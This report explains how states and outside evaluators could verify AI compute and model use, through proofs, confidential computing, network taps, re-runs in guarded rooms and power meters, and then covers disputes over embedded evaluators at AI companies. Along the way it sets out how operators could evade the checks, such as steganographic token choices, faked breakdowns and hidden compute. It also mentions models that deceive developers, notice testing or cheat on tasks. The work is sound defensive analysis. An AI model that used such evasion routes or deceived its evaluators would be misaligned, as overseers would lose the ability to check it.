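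If the cups really hold 37 and 30, B could put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other and hope that A pairs each bucket with the cup that brings the total to 100. Half the time A will pair them the other way and count 107 and 93. After five rounds with freshly filled buckets, B has a one in 32 chance of escaping detection. This protection against cheating is called the proof's soundness, and A can make it as strong as A likes by asking for more rounds.

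An honest B reveals nothing, because A knew before the game that both counts would be 100. A could have written down the whole record without meeting B, so the record can't contain B's secret.

### The same proof for a warhead

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to prove that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Their method starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. The host must then show that another object matches it.

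A beam of 14-MeV neutrons, which are fast enough to penetrate heavy metal, passes through each object to a bank of detectors. Fewer neutrons get through where the object is thick or dense, so the counts would form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with counts. If a detector behind a genuine warhead would record *T* neutrons, the host preloads 5,000 − *T*, so the detector should finish at the agreed total of 5,000. The detectors show counts as tiny bubbles in a gel, so they have no electronics in which anyone could hide a memory or a switch.

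The inspectors choose at random which bank of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other object, as A did with the cups and buckets. If the objects match, every detector in both banks shows about 5,000 and the picture is blank. Neutrons arrive at random, so the counts vary by about 71 either way, or 1.4 per cent. The host has to give its preloads matching random variation so that the inspectors can't learn about the warhead from the counts.

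The team tested the idea in computer simulations of an unclassified object made partly of tungsten. When they removed 543 grams of the tungsten, the missing piece showed up clearly in the counts. A host that cheats, or preloads the detectors wrongly by accident, therefore risks exposing part of the design, which gives it a strong reason to be honest and careful.

An information barrier records the secret and then hides it, so both sides have to trust the device. This method never records the secret, but it can only compare two objects, so the inspectors still have to know that the reference warhead is real.

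### Proofs for running a model

For a language model, a commitment to the approved weights replaces the reference warhead. The commitment is a kind of hash that B can't later match to other weights. B runs the model, records the intermediate numbers, and turns the run into a long chain of arithmetic statements. It then produces a short file showing that the statements hold for the committed weights and lead to the answer B gave. A can check the file on an ordinary computer.

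Checking a calculation is often much faster than doing it. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications. To check the product, A can multiply both sides of the equation by one random column of numbers. This takes about 300 million multiplications, and if the product is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems combine many checks of this kind and add masking to hide the numbers.

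B's part takes more computation, because B has to commit to a huge number of intermediate results and prove steps that are harder than multiplication. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, say that leading proof systems need thousands of times as much computation as running the model, and up to 15 minutes for one token from a model with 13 billion weights. The 15-minute figure may be misleading. According to *Sable* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token on a model of this size, or about 0.4 seconds per token. The two figures agree if the 15 minutes covered a single pass over some 2,000 tokens.

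*Sable* describes a faster system than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a better chip. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model with 32 billion weights, proving takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token, or 15 to 24 thousandths of a second per token. Running the model on the chip assumed for B's site would take about 0.16 thousandths of a second per token, so proving takes roughly 100 to 150 times as long. The system doesn't hide the weights yet, so its proofs are not, strictly speaking, zero-knowledge proofs.

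FlashProve, another recent system, does hide them. It handles a much larger model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and takes a similar time per weight used. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) quotes FlashProve's proving time as about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-chip system needs to read the same text. Attestable, a start-up, claims 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model. That is about 0.6 trillionths of a second per weight and token, in line with the other systems. But noze points out that Attestable hasn't said which proof system it uses or released what outsiders would need to repeat the test.

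Song raises the more awkward problem that most of these systems prove a whole-number version of the model, while companies run models with rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes choose different words, and then an honest company cannot produce a proof, which would give A and B a false alarm. Song's own system checks random samples of the real calculation and allows for rounding. It needed 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and the mathematical argument that this version hides everything is unfinished. At its default settings, a company could also skip almost half of the work and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much computing for the proof. Song works alone, and other specialists have yet to review the system.

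Some headline numbers need even more caution. *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete proofs only for small pieces of a model and extrapolated the results to GPT-2. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a whole session of a coding assistant in 100 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds, so the inspector has much less work to do than the prover.

B would need to prove only a sample of its answers. It could record a hash of each answer, and A could then pick one in 10,000 for proof. If proving an answer took 100 times as much computing as producing it, the proofs would add 1 per cent to B's computing. If B secretly used an unapproved model for 1 per cent of its answers, A would have a 99 per cent chance of catching it after 500 such proofs. However, Song notes that such a proof shows that a company possesses a correct calculation but doesn't show which chips did it. A would learn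 that the sampled answers came from the approved model, but not what the rest of the site was doing.

### Proofs for training

Training is much harder to prove because it consists of an enormous number of steps, each of which changes the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that the Kaizen system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with only 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of a million steps would take about 28 years.

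Researchers have made progress by limiting what they prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only further training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each step of 2,048 tokens took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on how many weights were added. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training with a challenge of 512 tokens instead of proving every step. For models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights, this took 16 to 131 seconds, plus about two minutes per billion weights for the commitment.

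A could not learn from any of this how much computing B used to train a model of a trillion weights. Even if proving a full training run took only 100 times as much computing as the run itself, as with the best proofs for inference, proving the five-week run described earlier would occupy B's whole site for almost ten years. Ansari also rates proof of training among the least mature methods, although treaties would need it most.

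Jin and colleagues therefore combine hashes with confidential computing. The company trains at full speed on ordinary chips and hashes the intermediate results as it goes. Later, the customer picks a few pieces of the work, and a protected processor repeats them and reports whether the results match the hashes. This takes much less computation than a proof, but the customer has to trust the processor's maker again.

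### What is practical now

Two parties who trust the chip's maker can already test a commercial model against secret questions. The 2026 test used a small model, but larger ones should fit. Eight B200 chips together have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. But according to Yin and Wang, a customer can't yet get an attestation for the software that controls the links between such chips.

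It is only partly practical to show that a site serves the tested model. Anthropic has noted that not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, and chips without it can't attest to anything. Zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of the answers might cover those chips within a few years, but a state should not rely on the proofs until independent experts have tried to break them.

Neither method can currently show that B stayed below a limit on training or that its chips did no other work. Verifying either claim requires an account of the whole site.

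| | Confidential computing | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust needed** | The chip's maker, and whoever can get at the machine | The mathematics and the checking software, but no chip maker |
| **Leakage** | The agreed result, and possibly everything if someone breaks the chip | Only that the claim is true, if the system really hides the weights, which some don't yet |
| **Slowdown** | 1–3% for well-configured inference and up to 40% for badly configured; 10–13% for training on one eight-chip server | Roughly 100 times the cost of inference in the fastest systems; far too slow for full training |
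| **Readiness** | Usable for commercial models, with one published trial on real secrets; not safe to assume for state secrets | Research prototypes, some of them for models with more than 30 billion weights |

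## How to re-run a sample of the work in a jointly guarded room

To account for its whole site, state B needs a record of what its chips did, and state A needs a way to test that record. Recomputation means running a small part of the recorded work again to see whether it gives the recorded result. If A's inspectors choose that part at random after B hands over the record, B can't know in advance which entries will be checked.

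### From snapshots of weights to copies of traffic

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this for training in 2023. As Ansari summarises it, software built into each AI chip would save a snapshot of the model's weights from time to time, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server the inspecting party trusts. Inspectors would later pick some chips and examine their logs. They could start from one snapshot, repeat the training on the data B says it used, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

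This would not be enough for A and B. A could learn little about inference from snapshots, because inference doesn't change the weights. The recorder is also part of a chip in B's building, so A would have to trust that neither the chip's maker nor B had tampered with it.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, move the recorder to the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. They reason that hidden work is of little use to B if its results can't leave the building. Most useful results, such as a new model's weights or a million answers, are large files that have to leave by cable. B must therefore be able to explain everything that travels along those cables.

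The recording would work like this:

1. B disconnects its chips from the outside world except for a few optical fibres, and inspectors make sure that there are no other connections.
2. All traffic on these fibres passes through a gateway. B decrypts incoming requests just before the gateway and encrypts the answers just after it, so the gateway handles readable data.
3. The gateway removes places where B could hide a message. Data travels in small packets, each with a header that contains connection numbers and similar details. A sender could encode a secret in those numbers or in the gaps between packets, so the gateway replaces the numbers with random ones and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
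4. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable, hashes the contents of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to A.
5. B keeps the data itself, with a list showing which requests and answers each hash covers.

If one side chose the random numbers for the headers, it could hide its own messages in them. Each side's machine therefore commits to a number before it receives the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.

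B has to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site of 100,000 chips could send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), while A would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. These upper limits assume very wasteful packaging, with about 200 bytes added to every token. Sensible packaging could cut them by several orders of magnitude. The archive would also contain users' conversations, which creates a privacy problem.

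An inspector can recover a very short message from its hash by guessing. The paper calculates that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. It recommends putting at least ten tokens in each package, or hashing a hundred packets together.

### What happens in the room

The hashes commit B to a record but don't show that the record describes lawful work. For that, someone has to examine the data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that Cankaya wrote for MIRI, describes a sealed room where computers belonging to both sides do this:

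1. A sends in the hashes it has picked, along a fibre that carries signals in one direction only.
2. B supplies the data behind those hashes, the model's weights, and the settings it used.
3. A's computer and B's computer each hash the data to confirm that it is what the tap recorded.
4. Each computer runs the work again and compares the result with the recorded one.
5. Each then checks the work against the rule, for example whether it was inference or training and whether the model is on the approved list.
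6. The two computers compare their conclusions. If these agree, a short signed verdict leaves the room and goes to both sides.

The draft distinguishes three ways the re-run can go wrong. If B can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, B fails the check outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, B may have lied about the settings or the work, or the equipment may be faulty. If the two computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room. The last two cases call for an investigation, and the states have to agree beforehand how to conduct one.

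A could also cause a disagreement on purpose, for example by making its computer "fail" whenever B's data contains a certain secret. The failure would reveal one bit to A. The draft therefore proposes a limit on how many such failures the two sides will tolerate. If they allowed ten a month, A could learn very little this way.

Cankaya's draft puts the room inside B's data centre, so that B's secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form. A neutral country would be a safer place for A's computers, but B would have to send its weights and its users' conversations there. B might accept that for a commercial model but would almost certainly refuse for a military one. A jointly guarded room in B's data centre therefore looks more realistic, provided A's guards can watch A's equipment at all times.

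The room can be small. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Re-running 10,000 such answers takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. B's whole site could do that in half a second, and one server with eight chips could do it in under two hours.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Nobody knows how to build a single computer that both states trust, though that would be the obvious design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others, who found that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip. For instance, researchers have shown that a saboteur can change how a chip behaves by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding a circuit or changing the layout. According to Cankaya's draft, nuclear arms control specialists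 spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

The proposed system requires each state to trust only its own computers. A's tap and A's computer in the room handle B's secrets, so B has to assume that they will send those secrets to A if they can. Their only outgoing connection is an optical fibre. B fits it with a splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light so that B receives an identical copy of the signal. B then works out what the message should be and compares it with the copy.

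The light could still carry extra information, such as through slight variations in colour or timing. B's equipment therefore converts the message into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light at times B chooses. B could alter the message at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to A's device, which checks that the message is unchanged.

B can't make the room falsely report that all is well, because A's computer has to agree. The only parts both sides must trust are the splitters, the one-way links and the walls. A common type of splitter is just two glass fibres fused together, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Either side could also remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

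Re-running a large model requires fast chips, and A may have none that it made itself. The draft proposes that A use a small, simple computer of its own to give instructions to faster chips it doesn't trust. Since A's equipment has held B's weights, B won't let it leave the building unless both sides are sure that its memory is empty. The radiation detectors used on warheads raised the same problem.

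All of this depends on information having no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues list radio waves, signals on the power line and changes in heat as ways information could leave a sealed building. They leave it to others to block these routes and guard the site. They also say the gateway as a whole still needs testing, although its parts are familiar. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of network taps to keep exact records of trades.

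### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

A computer rounds numbers, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

AI chips do billions of such additions for every token, and the order can vary with the type of chip, the software, and how many requests are processed together. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but a language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the choice, and all the later tokens may change too.

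Inspectors can avoid the worst of this by feeding the recorded answer back into the declared model instead of having the model write a new one. *DiFR* (2025) uses this approach to check whether the model could plausibly have produced each token in the answer. B must declare exactly how it ran the model, including the weights, the precision of the numbers, the rules for choosing among candidate tokens, and the starting value of the random number generator. The method then scores how far the recorded answer departs from the expected one. A low score is consistent with harmless rounding differences, while a high score suggests that B used another model or other settings.

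The inspectors have to decide how many differences between an answer and its re-run to accept. Suppose an honest answer of 1,000 tokens differs from the re-run in two places on average, and an answer from a cheaper model in 30. If inspectors accept up to ten differences, they will reject fewer than one in 10,000 honest answers and accept fewer than one in 10,000 from the cheaper model. Real models may be harder to tell apart, especially if B has changed its model only slightly.

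Any tolerance also lets B hide a message by choosing between tokens that are both acceptable. Using results from Rinberg and others, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape in this way. At that rate, if every chip at B's site produced 2,000 tokens a second, 20 million bits a second could leave unnoticed, enough to smuggle out a model of a trillion one-byte weights in less than five days. This is a worst case, which assumes that the whole site is busy and B controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak that remains in their design.

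The best remedy is to remove the differences. Models already give identical results if the chips, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that gives identical results however the requests are grouped, reportedly with little loss of speed. If B records all its settings, inspectors could then demand an exact match. B's engineers would have to carefully record every change to their software, and they may well resist if it changes daily.

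### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share *p* of B's recorded work breaks the rule, for example because an unapproved model did it. The chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 checks without a failure, A can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the recorded work broke the rule. After 10,000 it can say less than 0.03 per cent. The 95 per cent means that if B had cheated more than this, it would have had less than a one in 20 chance of getting through all the checks.

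A site ten times as large needs no more checks to establish the same percentage, because the formula doesn't include the size of the site. But 1 per cent of a large site is a lot of computing. At B's site, that is 1,000 chips, which perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

| Checks in 90 days, none failed | Share of cheating is below | Equivalent in chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
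| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 9.3 × 10²² |
| 27,000 (300 a day) | 0.011% | 11 | 3.5 × 10²² |

If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, 300 checks are plenty, because the work they could miss is only 3 per cent of the limit. If the limit is 10²⁴, they could miss three times the limit, and A would need more than 930 checks to rule that out.

The last row pools 90 days of checks. If A considered each day separately, it could conclude from 300 checks only that less than 1 per cent of that day's work was illicit. Over 90 days, those limits add up to 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Pooling the checks reduces this total to about a ninetieth, because a state that cheated with 1 per cent of its chips every day would have to escape detection 90 times in a row. However, the pooled figure covers the period as a whole, and B might have done all the illicit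 work on a single day.

The calculation rests on three assumptions. First, each piece of work must have a chance of being picked that is proportional to the computing it used. Otherwise B could put its cheating into a few enormous jobs that inspectors would rarely pick. Second, every check must detect any breach in the work it covers. If only one check in ten does, the figures in the second column become ten times as large. Third, B must be unable to predict which work will be picked. Jin and colleagues warn that if inspectors start checking before the work is finished, B may notice which parts they favour and cheat elsewhere. A should therefore pick its sample for each period only after receiving all of that period's hashes.

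Deterring a violation takes far fewer checks than being confident of catching it. In the earlier invented example, a 20 per cent chance of being caught was enough to deter B. If 1 per cent of the work is illicit, 23 checks provide that chance.

### Work that left no record

Sampling can show only that the recorded work is what B says it is. If B used 5,000 chips for a job that never appeared in the record, A could check every entry and find nothing wrong. The gateway makes it hard to get the results of such a job out of the building, but some valuable results are very short. For example, a hidden model might find a weakness in an enemy's software that can be described in a few lines. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site twice the size of B's could leak roughly 1,000 bits a day, or about one sentence, through faked breakdowns alone. An engineer could also memorise the result and walk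 out with it.

A therefore needs compute accounting, which means checking that the declared work adds up to everything the chips could have done. Inspectors already know how many chips the site has. Their re-runs show how long each kind of declared work takes on the same type of chip. If the site had 72 million chip-hours in 30 days and the declared work needed 71 million, at most one million were left for anything else.

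It is difficult to know how much time the work needed. Suppose B's software normally achieves 40 per cent of the chips' top speed and B secretly improves it to 45 per cent. B could then finish the declared work in 89 per cent of the time it claims and have the equivalent of 11,000 chips free for something else. At the higher speed, those chips would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months and a limit of 10²⁴ in just over two days. Ten thousand clean checks wouldn't expose this, because the answers in the record would all be genuine.

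The rounding differences that complicate a re-run can also help reveal a false account from B. They depend on the software and on how many requests the chips processed together, so if B misstates either, the last digits may not match. Cankaya and colleagues also propose tapping the cables between the chips to capture the calculations themselves. These cables carry far more data than those that leave the building, and delays on them slow the work. Cankaya's draft suggests challenges to the chips' memory as another source of evidence.

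A and B might adopt a rule that requires each state to account for 98 per cent of its chip-hours. Under that rule, accurate timing is more important than the number of checks. If inspectors were uncertain by 11 per cent about how long the declared work took, they could not confirm that a state had met the requirement.

### What a power meter adds

Every operation uses energy, so inspectors might be able to test B's accounts with a meter on the power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how well this works when the operator tries to deceive the inspectors, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They took measurements on single Nvidia A100 chips and worked out how much hidden computing could run without making the reading look suspicious.

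The margin is very wide. Even if inspectors trust the meter and have confirmed the number format of the declared work, the most that B could hide is between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's capacity for work of the declared kind. The team achieved the lower figure in an experiment. The upper figure comes from a calculation that makes every worst-case assumption at once, and perhaps no real job could reach it. This figure can exceed 1 because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

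Re-running the declared work to measure how much energy it needs would lower the upper figure to 0.34, but only if A also knows how fast B's chips were running. No method of finding that out is ready for use, and without that information the figure stays near 1. If A could make every additional check in the study, and B's hidden work were of a particular realistic kind, the figure would fall to 0.059.

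Kimpson and colleagues don't extend these results to a whole data centre, where thousands of machines share power and cooling. If their best figure held for B's site, it would correspond to 5,900 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 16 months. The 5 per cent error in energy readings considered earlier was therefore optimistic for anyone relying on a meter alone.

Inspectors can still use meters to catch crude lies, such as a hall that B declares idle but that draws full power. The study also gives one reason to support compute accounting: the more of a machine's time the declared work takes up, the less time is left for hidden work, and a fully occupied machine has none, whatever its power reading. Inspectors should therefore use power readings to support an account of the chips' time, not to replace it.

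### Why training is harder to re-run

An answer to a user takes seconds to produce and depends only on the request, the weights and the settings. A training run can last weeks, and each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To check a step from the middle of a run, inspectors need the exact state of the model at the start of that step.

The spot-checks by Jin and colleagues, described earlier, show this is possible on a small scale for the further training of a finished model. Their system divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps, and hashes only the data at the edges of each block. For a model with 14 billion weights, the recording slowed training by 11 to 28 per cent, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes on a protected processor. Smaller models slowed down more, so the slowdown may be smaller still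 for very large ones.

Larger blocks need fewer hashes and less storage, but rounding errors build up over the longer re-run, so inspectors have to accept a looser match. In training, the errors stayed small enough for a useful check. But when Jin and colleagues checked inference in a common low-precision format, the errors were so large that an attacker could use them to escape detection, so the researchers had to use a more precise format.

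A run the size of B's would be much more demanding to check. Suppose B trains its trillion-weight model in 200,000 steps over five weeks, with each step taking the whole site 15 seconds. A guarded room with 1,000 chips would need 25 minutes per step, so it could re-run 300 steps in slightly more than five days, which is acceptable.

Storage is the bigger problem. If B saves 14 bytes per weight, including the running averages that the training software keeps, each snapshot takes up 14 terabytes. Snapshots of all 200,000 steps would fill 2,800 petabytes, more than twice the largest estimate for a whole year of users' answers. Saving only every hundredth step would take 28 petabytes. But A would also have to check steps that don't immediately follow a snapshot, because otherwise B would know which steps were safe to falsify. For those steps, B would have to repeat the training from the previous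 snapshot to recover the missing state. For 300 checks, this would occupy B's whole site for about two and a half days. The repeated training would also have to reproduce the original exactly, or the hashes wouldn't match.

Some newer kinds of training are easier to check. When a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, much of the computing is inference, so inspectors could re-run individual attempts the same way they would re-run answers to users. They would still have to check the steps in which B adjusted the weights.

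The gateway also reveals less about training than about inference. Most of the data in a training run moves between chips and never leaves the building. Until B moves the finished weights or uses the model, an undeclared run might produce almost no outside traffic. A would have to discover it by other means, such as finding that some of B's chip-hours are unaccounted for.

### The pilots of 2026

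Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on its rack of H200 chips. The firm has separate projects on hashing packets, designing taps, analysing power use and proving that a machine's memory is empty. Its account of the pilot does not yet include results.

The other pilot puts more emphasis on attacking the verification equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a research institute, on two servers with eight H100 chips each. The servers will keep doing ordinary work while Lucid uses its equipment to try to establish where the chips are, what jobs they are doing, and which model they have loaded. The institute decides how to attack the equipment and doesn't show Lucid its plan beforehand. Lucid and the institute agreed on publication rules before any testing.

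This independence is valuable because a state could build a copy of the equipment and practise attacking it in secret, as Cankaya's draft points out. Public attacks give the designers a chance to find the same weaknesses first.

Lucid's article is a plan and contains no findings yet. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent on H100 benchmarks. An error of that size at B's site would amount to 10,000 chips, and benchmarks don't test the estimate against an operator who is trying to deceive inspectors. Unlike Cankaya's design, Lucid's first design relies partly on the chips' own attestations, so it still requires trust in the chips' maker. It never copies the full traffic, which protects users but leaves less to re-run. Lucid intends to develop recomputation for later tests.

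Lucid Computing reports that, in Amodo's assessment, the methods for comparing a re-run with the original have advanced well, but work on securing the computers that do the re-running, making sure that taps are correctly installed, and guarding the site is behind schedule. At the time of that assessment, nobody had begun testing a recomputation system by attacking it.

Lucid says its system is not fit for a treaty and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. B's site has 12,500 servers, and someone would have to install the equipment and confirm that every cable matches the plan.

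## What outside evaluators may see and publish at AI companies

No state yet inspects a rival's AI data centres, but in 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These embedded evaluators have access to a company's internal systems and assess its safety work. That autumn, companies and evaluators argued over how much the evaluators could see and how much of it they could publish. The argument was mostly about commercial secrets, and it shows how companies guard them even after promising to open up.

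Evaluators used to test models mainly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why this isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, and it may notice that it is being tested. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

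### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic pledged in September to give independent evaluators the access an employee has. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September. Both companies also made promises about publication. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

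OpenAI set out its own terms on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas to assess and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises the four areas as the company's safety cases, its most important safeguards, its models' dangerous abilities, and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. Under the principles, evaluators should get access in proportion to the question, within limits set by law, security and intellectual property. This access was already narrower than Altman had promised, since an employee doesn't have to justify each document she opens.

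Evaluators and researchers published their own proposals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising alarms in its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter that also asked for protection from retaliation.

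Apollo and OpenAI agree that an assessment should start from defined claims, but they disagree about what this implies. For an evaluator, a claim is a reason to examine anything that might refute it, though a company can also use the claim to limit what the evaluator may examine.

### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said that on 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

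Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

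Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but as of mid-October the two had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, Anthropic may approve Faculty's reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

AI companies have already given an outside evaluator access to their best internal models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote each company a private report and needed the companies' approval to include non-public facts in the public one.

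After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted their report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that how they wrote it was influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

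That admission shows that a company can influence a report even if it has no right to approve it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's protocols cover the scope of each assessment, a secure place to work on site, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, and the timing of publication. The company linked the programme to the White House accord.

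Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives outside evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use. OpenAI's list of these resources, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
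| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of suspicious behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods only; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by scored attempts; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | Samples of checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run | One training run; less than METR had proposed |
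| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI decides on any further access; no publication of results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Few published details; the reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

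OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### How the terms compare with the pledges

The agreements don't provide the access that Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. METR had asked in October for roughly the code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than that proposal, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The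 magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

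OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and they said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Boise State Public Radio doesn't report OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, and the dispute over evaluators may not have been the cause.

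Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors because OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

OpenAI has come closer to keeping its word on publication. Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions and can tell readers about the limits they worked under, but they can't publish everything they find.

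### Terms on what evaluators may see

A company has good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can browse all its files could learn in weeks what the company took years to discover, and every additional account on its systems gives hackers another way in. Evaluators reply that they can't know beforehand which file will matter, which is partly why the Hugging Face investigators needed two more visits.

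Transluce's terms offer a partial solution. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. Readers still won't know what Transluce would have found with the access it was denied, and if OpenAI refuses most requests, Transluce might have to conclude that it couldn't assess the tests at all.

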